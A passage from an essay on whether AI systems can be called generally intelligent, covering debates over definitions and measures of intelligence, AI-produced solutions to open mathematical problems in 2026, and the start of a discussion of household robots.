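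Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out any computation, and Hassabis described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

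Goldfeder and colleagues replied that even if brains are approximate Turing machines, limited memory, time and attention confine us to a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer to Hassabis's theoretical point, because generality in his sense can't explain why a person is more general than an old home computer. With unlimited time and memory, the computer could also learn anything computable, by trying one program after another until it found one that fitted the data.

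His examples are harder to answer, because people can learn algebraic geometry even though humans did not evolve to do it. LeCun's side can reply that mathematicians reuse abilities that evolved for other purposes, but abilities with so many new uses are much of what people mean by general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues nearly concede this when they cite the coffee test as a reminder that human intelligence adapts well to unseen environments.

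The two men disagreed about whether human-level intelligence made sense as a goal, but they were closer on the AI systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both doubted language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system acquires new skills.

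They think a definition of the field's goal should be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject the main definitions of AGI on these grounds. They call the Hendrycks scale inconsistent because it treats human cognition as general. They see the same flaw in Hassabis's definition, a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can, and think it also seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which they say nobody could assess because the list of tasks would keep growing. They think speed of learning avoids that problem. Their proposal resembles Chollet's, except that they refuse to call the result general and don't want human performance as the benchmark.

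A system can learn some tasks quickly and others slowly, so any overall measure of its learning speed depends on which tasks are included. Suppose one system takes an hour to learn a new piece of mathematics and 100 hours to learn a new chore, while another takes 10 hours for either. The first has the shorter average learning time only if mathematics makes up more than about 91% of the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside human reach only if they have "utility", but they leave utility undefined and say that the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. The definition still affects the measurement, because it determines which of those tasks count.

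Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. Training one system on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on a single problem. They say the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. This may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't show that generality is impossible to measure. Results from 2026 also partly contradict their prediction, since GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, helped to solve open mathematical problems and mastered unfamiliar games. But they allow for generalists that divide the work among specialised parts internally, which makes the prediction hard to refute, because anyone could describe a successful generalist as a collection of specialists.

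### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a milder position in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and accept that it is more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. They deny only that anyone can reduce it to a single number without making arbitrary choices. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give a very different score.

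They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either because evolution didn't shape it and it has no biological needs. We should therefore expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with poor ones in patterns that no person shows. An AI system that had proved a famous conjecture but couldn't learn to clear a table would need no special explanation, though the same combination in a person would astonish a neurologist.

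Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network then misidentifies what is in it. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 showed that the networks were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who have concluded from such errors that the networks never learned the concepts. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

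From this, Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure at one task doesn't disprove general intelligence, and that success at one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't prove it. Both conclusions are sound. But they go too far in adding that nobody should use tests of a single capacity to generalise about a system's overall capacities, because even when two abilities are only weakly connected, having one is some evidence of having the other.

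Some of their other examples are about equipment more than intelligence. They point out that humans would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and that it would be unfair to call a language model stupid because its server was put in a desert without power. Like the argument from paralysis, these examples are a reason to excuse clumsy grippers but not bad decisions.

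### Jaggedness

AI researchers use the term "jaggedness" for very uneven performance across tasks that people would expect to be similarly hard. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell explains why jaggedness undermines the usual reading of test scores. Although one skill often predicts similar skills in people, she argues that it does not in AI systems.

In one word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the size of the fruit is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when a problem contained an irrelevant detail like this. A teacher who saw a pupil solve the problem without that detail would expect the pupil to solve it with the detail too.

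Mitchell also points out that tests made for people rely on unstated assumptions. A bar exam can predict how a human candidate will do as a lawyer partly because the candidate hasn't memorised thousands of books. The same mark may not predict how well a language model would do the job. A system may also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. One neural network recognised malignant skin lesions very accurately, but it relied partly on the rulers that often appeared in photographs of them.

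Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to study it with the careful controls that psychologists use for babies and animals. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with her, mentions a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse, Clever Hans, tapped out answers with his hoof, but he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been responding to unconscious cues in people's posture. Nobody who poses an open research problem knows the answer, so the same control is in place, although people can still steer a system towards a promising method. Mitchell's objection therefore applies mainly to using a proof to infer abilities outside mathematics.

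Her examples may overstate how uneven the newest systems' abilities are. GPT-5.6 Sol played unfamiliar games poorly, which fits her account, but its successor closed that gap within weeks. The gap between AI's ability to write proofs and its ability to do housework has lasted longer.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

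Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1 |
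| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Almost any task fits this scheme. The actions can be lines of a proof or commands to a robot's arm, and the reward can be for a correct theorem or a full cup of coffee.

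The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight, so one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter could not give all environments the same weight because there are infinitely many of them. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would make every score zero.

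Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight in their measure of intelligence because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. With this weighting, agents that expect 10 score higher on average.

This measure gives Deep Blue a very low score because Deep Blue can only play chess, which has little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would rank above it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would do. They noted that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as we do.

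Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure Υ exactly, because it weights each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity K, and no program can find K for every environment. A deeper problem is that K depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but 20 bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that the switch can reverse the ranking of two agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) therefore makes the choice of weighting an explicit part of the definition.

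The choice of machine can determine which system ranks higher. If the one-digit program "0" describes a particular kitchen and every other program begins with 1, the kitchen has K = 1 and a weight of one half, while all other environments together have at most the other half. A robot that worked well in that kitchen and nowhere else would then outrank a system that failed there and excelled everywhere else.

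Such a machine is contrived, and more natural ones may behave better. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested agents on randomly generated programs for one simple reference machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. But even a natural machine gives some environments more weight than others. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure favours agents that do well in simple environments, although almost all environments are complex. A program that checks proofs is also much shorter than one that simulates a kitchen realistically, so a natural machine would probably give a mathematical environment far more weight than a domestic one. The measure avoids reference to humans by weighting environments by their simplicity, but few people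 care about tasks in proportion to how simple they are.

### How the weighting decides the ranking

The same problem arises with only two kinds of task. Suppose an AI prover scores 0.95 on research mathematics and 0.20 on chores, while an ordinary adult scores 0.05 and 0.95. These figures are invented. If mathematics has weight w and chores have weight 1 − w, the totals are

prover: 0.95w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 + 0.75w

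adult: 0.05w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.95 − 0.90w.

The prover ranks higher when 0.20 + 0.75w > 0.95 − 0.90w, which means that w must exceed 0.75/1.65, or about 45%.

| Weight of mathematics | Prover | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.14 |

Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how someone divides up the tasks. If the entries are algebra, geometry and chores, mathematics gets two thirds of the weight and the prover beats the adult by 0.70 to 0.35. If they are mathematics, cooking, cleaning and laundry, mathematics gets a quarter of the weight and the adult wins by about 0.73 to 0.39.

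*The Relativity of AGI* proves a general version of this point. It treats AGI as a property that a system has only relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of time and other resources. The proof that changing the probabilities can change the verdict uses one task the system does well and one it does badly, with the pass mark set between its two scores. The system passes if it always gets the first task and fails if it always gets the second. Always setting the same task is hardly a test of generality, but the example of the invented prover shows that much less extreme weightings can also reverse a ranking.

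A second theorem shows that a system can stop counting as general when the mix of test tasks changes. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails at no more than 5% of its tasks. If there is any task it can't do, testers can make it fail the standard by making that task slightly more than 5% of the test. The paper describes such shifts as "arbitrarily small", but its proof needs a shift larger than the allowed failure rate. A smaller shift is enough only if the system is already close to the limit.

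The paper concludes that no claim of AGI can be independent of the probabilities used to weight the tasks, but one of its own theorems suggests an exception. For a finite list of tasks, a system's worst possible average over all weightings is its lowest score on any task. A system that reaches the pass mark on every task therefore passes under every weighting. This standard still requires a list of tasks, and both the prover and the adult would fail it if the pass mark were 0.5.

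### Whether the concept is empty or relative to a purpose

A measure can depend on how its parts are weighted and still be meaningful. If bread gets more expensive and televisions get cheaper, whether prices have risen overall depends on what is in the shopping basket. Statisticians choose the basket to match what households buy, and people still treat inflation as meaningful. If every price doubles, prices have risen whatever the basket contains.

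Comparisons of intelligence work the same way. A system that scored 0.96 on mathematics and 0.97 on chores would outrank both the prover and the adult under every weighting, and a pocket calculator that scored 0.01 and 0 would rank below both. The weighting matters only when each system is better than the other at something. Chen and colleagues can therefore appeal to clear cases such as humans and calculators without stating any weights, but those cases don't settle the status of a system that proves theorems and fails at housework.

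The philosopher Rudolf Carnap found a similar confusion over the word "probability". Joseph Chen recounts that scholars had been attacking one another's definitions when some meant how strongly evidence supports a claim and others meant how often something happens in the long run. Carnap held that no broader concept covered both. The idea of probability still had content, but people had to state which meaning they intended. He also thought a proposed definition should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, since no fact would make it simply right or wrong.

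The weights can be chosen to suit the purpose of the measurement. Someone buying a domestic robot, for example, can give research mathematics no weight. To find out whether machines could take over most human work, one might weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, which would give research mathematics a tiny share. Many other tasks would then matter more than either mathematics or chores. If mathematics and chores together had 20% of the weight, the prover's advantage in mathematics could add at most 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 to its lead, and the adult's advantage in chores at most 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. A moderate difference in writing, planning or dealing with people could outweigh both.

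The formal argument refutes the idea of a single ranking that holds for every purpose, but it doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated. If one underlying ability determined every score, systems would rank in the same order whatever weight each task was given, and a proof would be excellent evidence of how well a system does household chores. The evidence is poor if machines use largely separate abilities to prove theorems and do chores, and changing the weights can't improve it.

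## What AI's solutions to open mathematical problems show

The four positions use different definitions, but they also depend on facts. Anyone who treats research mathematics as strong evidence of general intelligence assumes that AI systems do more than copy known arguments or try every possibility. People who prefer physical tests assume that robots fail at chores because their control systems lack some mental ability, and not just because their hands are clumsy. The positions also disagree about whether mathematical and physical abilities go together in machines. If they do, success in mathematics is also evidence of ability at physical tasks; otherwise, people who deny that there is a single general intelligence have a stronger case.

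How much the proofs show depends on who chose the problems, who supplied the approach, how the systems searched and how often they failed.

### The record of 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge in which mathematicians gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. AI models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help. From May onwards, AI models also solved famous problems.

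| Date (2026) | Problem and outcome | Who or what produced the result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture (1946), on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart: false | An internal OpenAI model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, on when polynomial formulas can undo other polynomial formulas: false in three or more dimensions | People working with Anthropic's Fable |
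| 1 August | Ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow: speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents in 88 hours |
| 6 October | Full or partial results on 372 open problems | An internal OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers: true | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude |

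The Algorithmic Bridge lists two less famous conjectures that AI also refuted in July, the 30-year-old Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture about flows in networks and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture about electric charges. OpenAI said its ten August problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It put the cost of each solution at under $2,000 (Willison, 2026).

The October release, which OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was much larger. Leech and colleagues counted 722 papers. According to OpenAI, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. One paper settles whether an algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians settled the version for whole numbers in 1970, but the version for fractions had remained open. Another paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture,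 which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can get closer to the best answer than a standard one already does.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December people and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The problems are ranked by how often papers mention them, so the ranking measures fame more than difficulty. djbinder credits the solutions partly to AI systems and partly to people with heavy AI assistance, a distinction that matters a good deal for what the results show about AI.

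### Who did what on Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI set its agents to work on this problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that all sides agree that all of the work built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who are outside the company, had pioneered in recent years.

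Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, with an outside force. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) recounts that Buckmaster announced this result one day before OpenAI announced its own, and that he gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa considerable credit. Live Science reported that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing about his and Alpöge's unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

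The agents' own contribution was a 166-page proof, which an OpenAI model checked in Lean. Viscosity counteracts blow-up, so making the method work for Navier–Stokes was a real advance. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did the equivalent of about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. Aaronson estimates that the computing cost $15 million or more.

OpenAI's proof needs the outside force. According to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof on 20 November that does not use an outside force.

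### Who did what on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane with real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If they do, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close to its expected value as possible.

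Alpöge, a number theorist, chose this problem himself and had been drawn to it since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account of the discovery. He began with an easier version of the setting, then steered the work towards another in which he saw a chance to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the collaboration lasted roughly six weeks.

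He published no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed, eight days earlier, what people should ask about such a proof:

- Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
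- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem it is supposed to prove?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that accepts or rejects each step?

Computers can do nearly all of this checking. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running the checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel, written independently by other programmers, checked about 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. People need to judge only whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which is easy when the statement is short and uses definitions that mathematicians have already vetted.

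On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written in ordinary prose. Torres says that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A much longer proof, written in Lean, was accepted within a day.

We can't tell from this how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge knew which simpler setting to start from and which ideas might combine, and a less expert user might have got nowhere with the same model. The proof is strong evidence that Claude can make a decisive contribution to very hard mathematics when working with a specialist, but much weaker evidence of what it can do alone.

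The October results are better evidence on that point. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, describes how a model given prompts of this kind solved problems she had failed to solve. The user names the problem, perhaps suggests earlier work to build on, and tells the model to check its results, write a Lean certificate and not give up. Suggesting earlier work can be a real hint, but it is far less help than weeks of expert guidance.

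### Why mathematics suits AI

In August 2025, the mathematician Aaron Pixton observed that language models are most useful where people can easily check their output. He gave the truth of a mathematical statement as an example of something hard to check. Models then wrote their proofs in prose, which an expert had to read line by line. A year later, models could often translate their own proofs into Lean. According to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model behind OpenAI's August results found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalised them in Lean.

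An exact checker is useful during training. The model attempts a problem many times, and the checker scores each attempt 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. No human has to mark the proofs, so developers can repeat the cycle millions of times.

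The checker also helps when the trained model attacks a new problem. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success. A mathematician who spends a month on each attempt can make about 480 in a 40-year career, which gives a 38% chance of solving the problem. Ten thousand AI agents making one attempt each have a 99.995% chance, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than one of the mathematician's.

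This works only if someone can pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. In the same example, about 10 of the 10,000 attempts are correct. A judge who accepts 1% of wrong proofs would accept about 100 of them along with the 10 correct ones, so more than nine out of ten accepted proofs would be wrong. Checking the proofs in Lean would leave only the 10 correct ones.

The example overstates how well brute force works, because attempts by copies of the same model are not independent. If a proof needs an idea that the model can't produce, p is zero and no number of agents will help.

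It is not known how much of the success comes from special training. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, wrote in May that many of the advances came from general-purpose language models with no special mathematical training. If so, the models that succeeded at mathematics also had a range of other abilities. But OpenAI has not published how it trained the model behind the October results. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, therefore thinks those results could reflect either a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be verified, "with no generality whatsoever".

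### What kinds of mathematics AI does well

In August the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous AI results so far were counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that refutes a general claim, whereas a proof of the claim has to cover every case. This pattern suggested that AI might have a narrow talent for finding unusual objects.

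Gowers doubted it, because mathematicians constantly look for things that exist, even when they are proving general theorems. Someone attempting a proof by induction, for example, may need to find a stronger statement that is easier to prove. He thought instead that the explanation was that language models know an enormous amount of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures. They should therefore do well whenever the best method is to try many reasonable ideas until one works. Many searches for counterexamples are like that, since one can test standard examples in turn or choose objects at random.

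Other searches need what Gowers calls a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. A mathematician may make a guess, work out why it failed, and use that to make a better one. Each choice leads to more choices, so there are soon too many paths for any computer to search unless most are ruled out early. Gowers found GPT-5.6 Pro weak at this. It repeatedly claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one, but after five such reductions there was still no obvious progress. He suggested that published proofs are poor material for learning this sense because they leave out the dead ends. A system that can easily run large searches is also under little pressure to learn to search selectively.

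His observation about counterexamples has not held up. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These counts don't test the explanation Gowers preferred, since wide knowledge and attempts that take little effort also help with proofs.

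Two of the early counterexamples suggest that the searches were guided. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. There are too many polynomial formulas to try them all, so something must have directed the search to promising ones. Schneier and Rafi (2026) suppose in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that the model combined a kind of learned intuition with a lot of computation.

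Most mathematicians tried to prove the unit distance conjecture because they believed that an elegant known arrangement of points was about the best possible. The OpenAI model refuted it with ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Schneier and Rafi think that a specialist in that field who had set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded, but no such specialist had a reason to look. The model wasn't limited to one specialism. This is a useful kind of generality within mathematics, though it depends more on breadth of knowledge than on depth of thought.

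The mathematician Roman Sauer describes a similar case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One of his favourite tricks replaces one kind of geometric object with another from ergodic theory, and he and two colleagues had published papers using it. OpenAI's model used the trick and those papers in two October solutions to problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. People who say that AI only recombines known ideas could cite the same solutions, because the trick was his. Both descriptions fit, since the model used an existing trick but recognised two unrelated places where it would work. Sauer says good mathematicians normally work this way too.

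### Whether AI systems have invented new ideas

In August Schneier and Rafi wrote that no AI system had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Gowers would accept that AI had done something close to this if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution to the cap-set problem. That solution used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and the method then turned out to be widely useful. Ideally, the AI's method would also seem beautiful and natural in hindsight.

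The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture meets part of that standard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found that the proof uses a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness". The idea surprised her but did not strike her as natural, and she suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

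She also found the paper almost unreadable. It relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out the argument, and many citations were irrelevant. To find out what one key component was for, she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced together the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. An expert who could prove the conjecture would normally be able to explain the proof to another expert, so the model's skills were uneven even within mathematics.

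Opinions also differ about the October paper on the zeta function, which showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. Leech and colleagues report that one commentator saw little new in the method, which makes two existing techniques compatible, while the number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. A result can therefore surprise experts even when it combines known techniques.

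In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a former research mathematician, thinks that theorems are the wrong thing to look at. He says one of his own best theorems was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later became the key to the result that made his name, his solution of a well-known conjecture. By this account, a famous proof can depend mostly on a definition that someone else supplied, or that the same person found years before.

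If Bessis is right, solving a stated problem measures the more visible part of mathematical ability. An open letter from leading mathematicians, quoted in Frank's *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), likewise calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. This objection concerns construct validity. Mathematicians used to accept the proxy because a person who solved a famous problem nearly always understood it. Machines produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

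However, solving a hard problem often requires new definitions, and an AI system created one in the Unique Games proof when it defined a new code. Bessis wrote in April, before the famous results, and his point is now more useful as a warning about what a proof leaves out than as a claim that machines can't supply new concepts.

### How often the systems fail, and who picks the problems

The answer to an open problem can't have been in the training data, but problems listed as open have occasionally been solved already. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős's questions changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because somebody noticed a years-old solution. Nobody could have overlooked a solution to a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

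Successes alone are weak evidence of reliability. If a company tries 100 famous problems with a system that has a 1% chance of solving each, it has a 63% chance of solving at least one. If it then announces only the successes, outsiders can't tell this system from one that solves everything it attempts. When OpenAI published its ten August results, it didn't say how many attempts had failed. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. The newsletter also noted that AI systems had solved three of the 50 open problems in a set from the research institute Epoch AI, and that these were mostly among the less interesting ones.

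Marcus made the same complaint about the October release, writing that "we know nothing about the failure rate". But TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore produced results on about 9% of them, or about 6% counting only the problems OpenAI considers fully solved. Marcus's other complaints still stand, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with short summaries of the model's attempts, and outsiders don't know how it chose the 4,000 problems.

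The 6% success rate was on problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve, so almost any individual mathematician would have scored zero. The low rate shows that the system can't solve every open problem it is given, and it limits what one can infer from a single result, but it is not evidence against the system's ability to solve open problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) makes this distinction by calling the early successes an existence proof, meaning that they show AI can contribute to research but not how often or at what level. To find out, Epoch had mathematicians grade its open problems by significance in advance.

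The second round of First Proof had the same merit, since people outside the AI companies chose the questions and published the failures. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (The Washington Post) that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Together, the four AI systems earned passing grades on seven of the ten problems.

The correctness of the October results is a smaller worry. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days. Repairs are normal in research mathematics.

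People also choose problems that suit machines, often unintentionally. An open problem becomes famous partly because someone has stated it precisely, and by then others have usually worked out which approaches fail. Frank points out that people gave the systems both the problems and the history of work on them. He compares mathematics with chess because both have formal rules, and he expects much less from AI in sciences where a researcher first has to notice that something needs explaining. Searching for a proof is more open-ended than this comparison suggests, but he is right that the systems started from a well-posed question.

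Much of a mathematician's work comes before or after that stage. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimated in October that AI made him about 50% more productive, although it could often do in minutes what would have taken him hours. The rest of the time goes to thinking of theorems worth proving, writing them down and reorganising them until they are clear, and AI was still bad at some of these tasks.

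The Navier–Stokes proof fits the suspicion that AI succeeds by searching more than any person could, but the typical October result fits it much less well. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000, so the $15 million spent on Navier–Stokes would have paid for at least 15,000 such results. Each took one agent a few hours and perhaps 20 million tokens (word fragments), which is a lot of text but not the work of many agents trying every approach. The result on zeros of the zeta function was an exception, since OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure.

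A narrow prover is more likely to succeed when proofs can be checked exactly and attempts are easy to repeat, so each proof is weaker evidence of general intelligence. Results obtained from a single prompt, in fields as distant as number theory and the theory of computation, are less likely to come from a narrow trick. The system could still be good only at mathematics.

### Replies to people who discount each result

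The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that, less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told him AI lacks real creativity because no AI had independently come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström regards this as moving the goalposts. He also points out that AI could hardly have met the new standard yet, because an open problem gains that sort of prestige over years, as other mathematicians try it and fail, and AI systems had been capable of independent research for less than a year.

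He is right about that standard, but the researcher's demand is partly reasonable. Posing good questions is a different ability from answering them, as Bessis argues, and there are quicker ways to test it. Mathematicians could judge questions without knowing whether AI or people wrote them, or count how many lead to interesting work within a year. Doing badly on these tests would not invalidate a system's proofs.

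In September, Aaronson was harsher about colleagues who dismiss each new result and say the next one will impress them. He recalls that in 2006 even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Problem. His test is whether people 20 years ago would have seen the news of the previous few weeks as the start of runaway AI progress. He thinks they clearly would have, and that nobody is entitled to change the criterion now.

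This is a good reply to someone who announced a criterion and then dropped it without explanation. But people in 2006 could have been wrong about what such a proof would show, as earlier researchers were about chess. They might reasonably have expected that a machine that could settle a Millennium Problem could also do most of what people do. Aaronson himself writes that progress is "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he still unloads the dishwasher.

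## How well robots do household tasks, and why they fail

Household robots also improved quickly in 2026. By December, one company's robot was folding clothes almost without help in homes it had never entered. Robots did much worse at other chores, and people remotely steered some of the robots that customers could already hire. Failing a chore is strong evidence against general intelligence only if the robot was physically capable of the chore, so the causes of the failures matter as much as their number.

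### What folding a towel requires

To fold a towel in an unfamiliar house, a robot first has to find the towel and locate its corners, most of which may be hidden in a heap. A cup would be easier, because six numbers are enough to record its position and orientation. A towel has no fixed shape, and even a rough record of 900 points on its surface takes 2,700 numbers.

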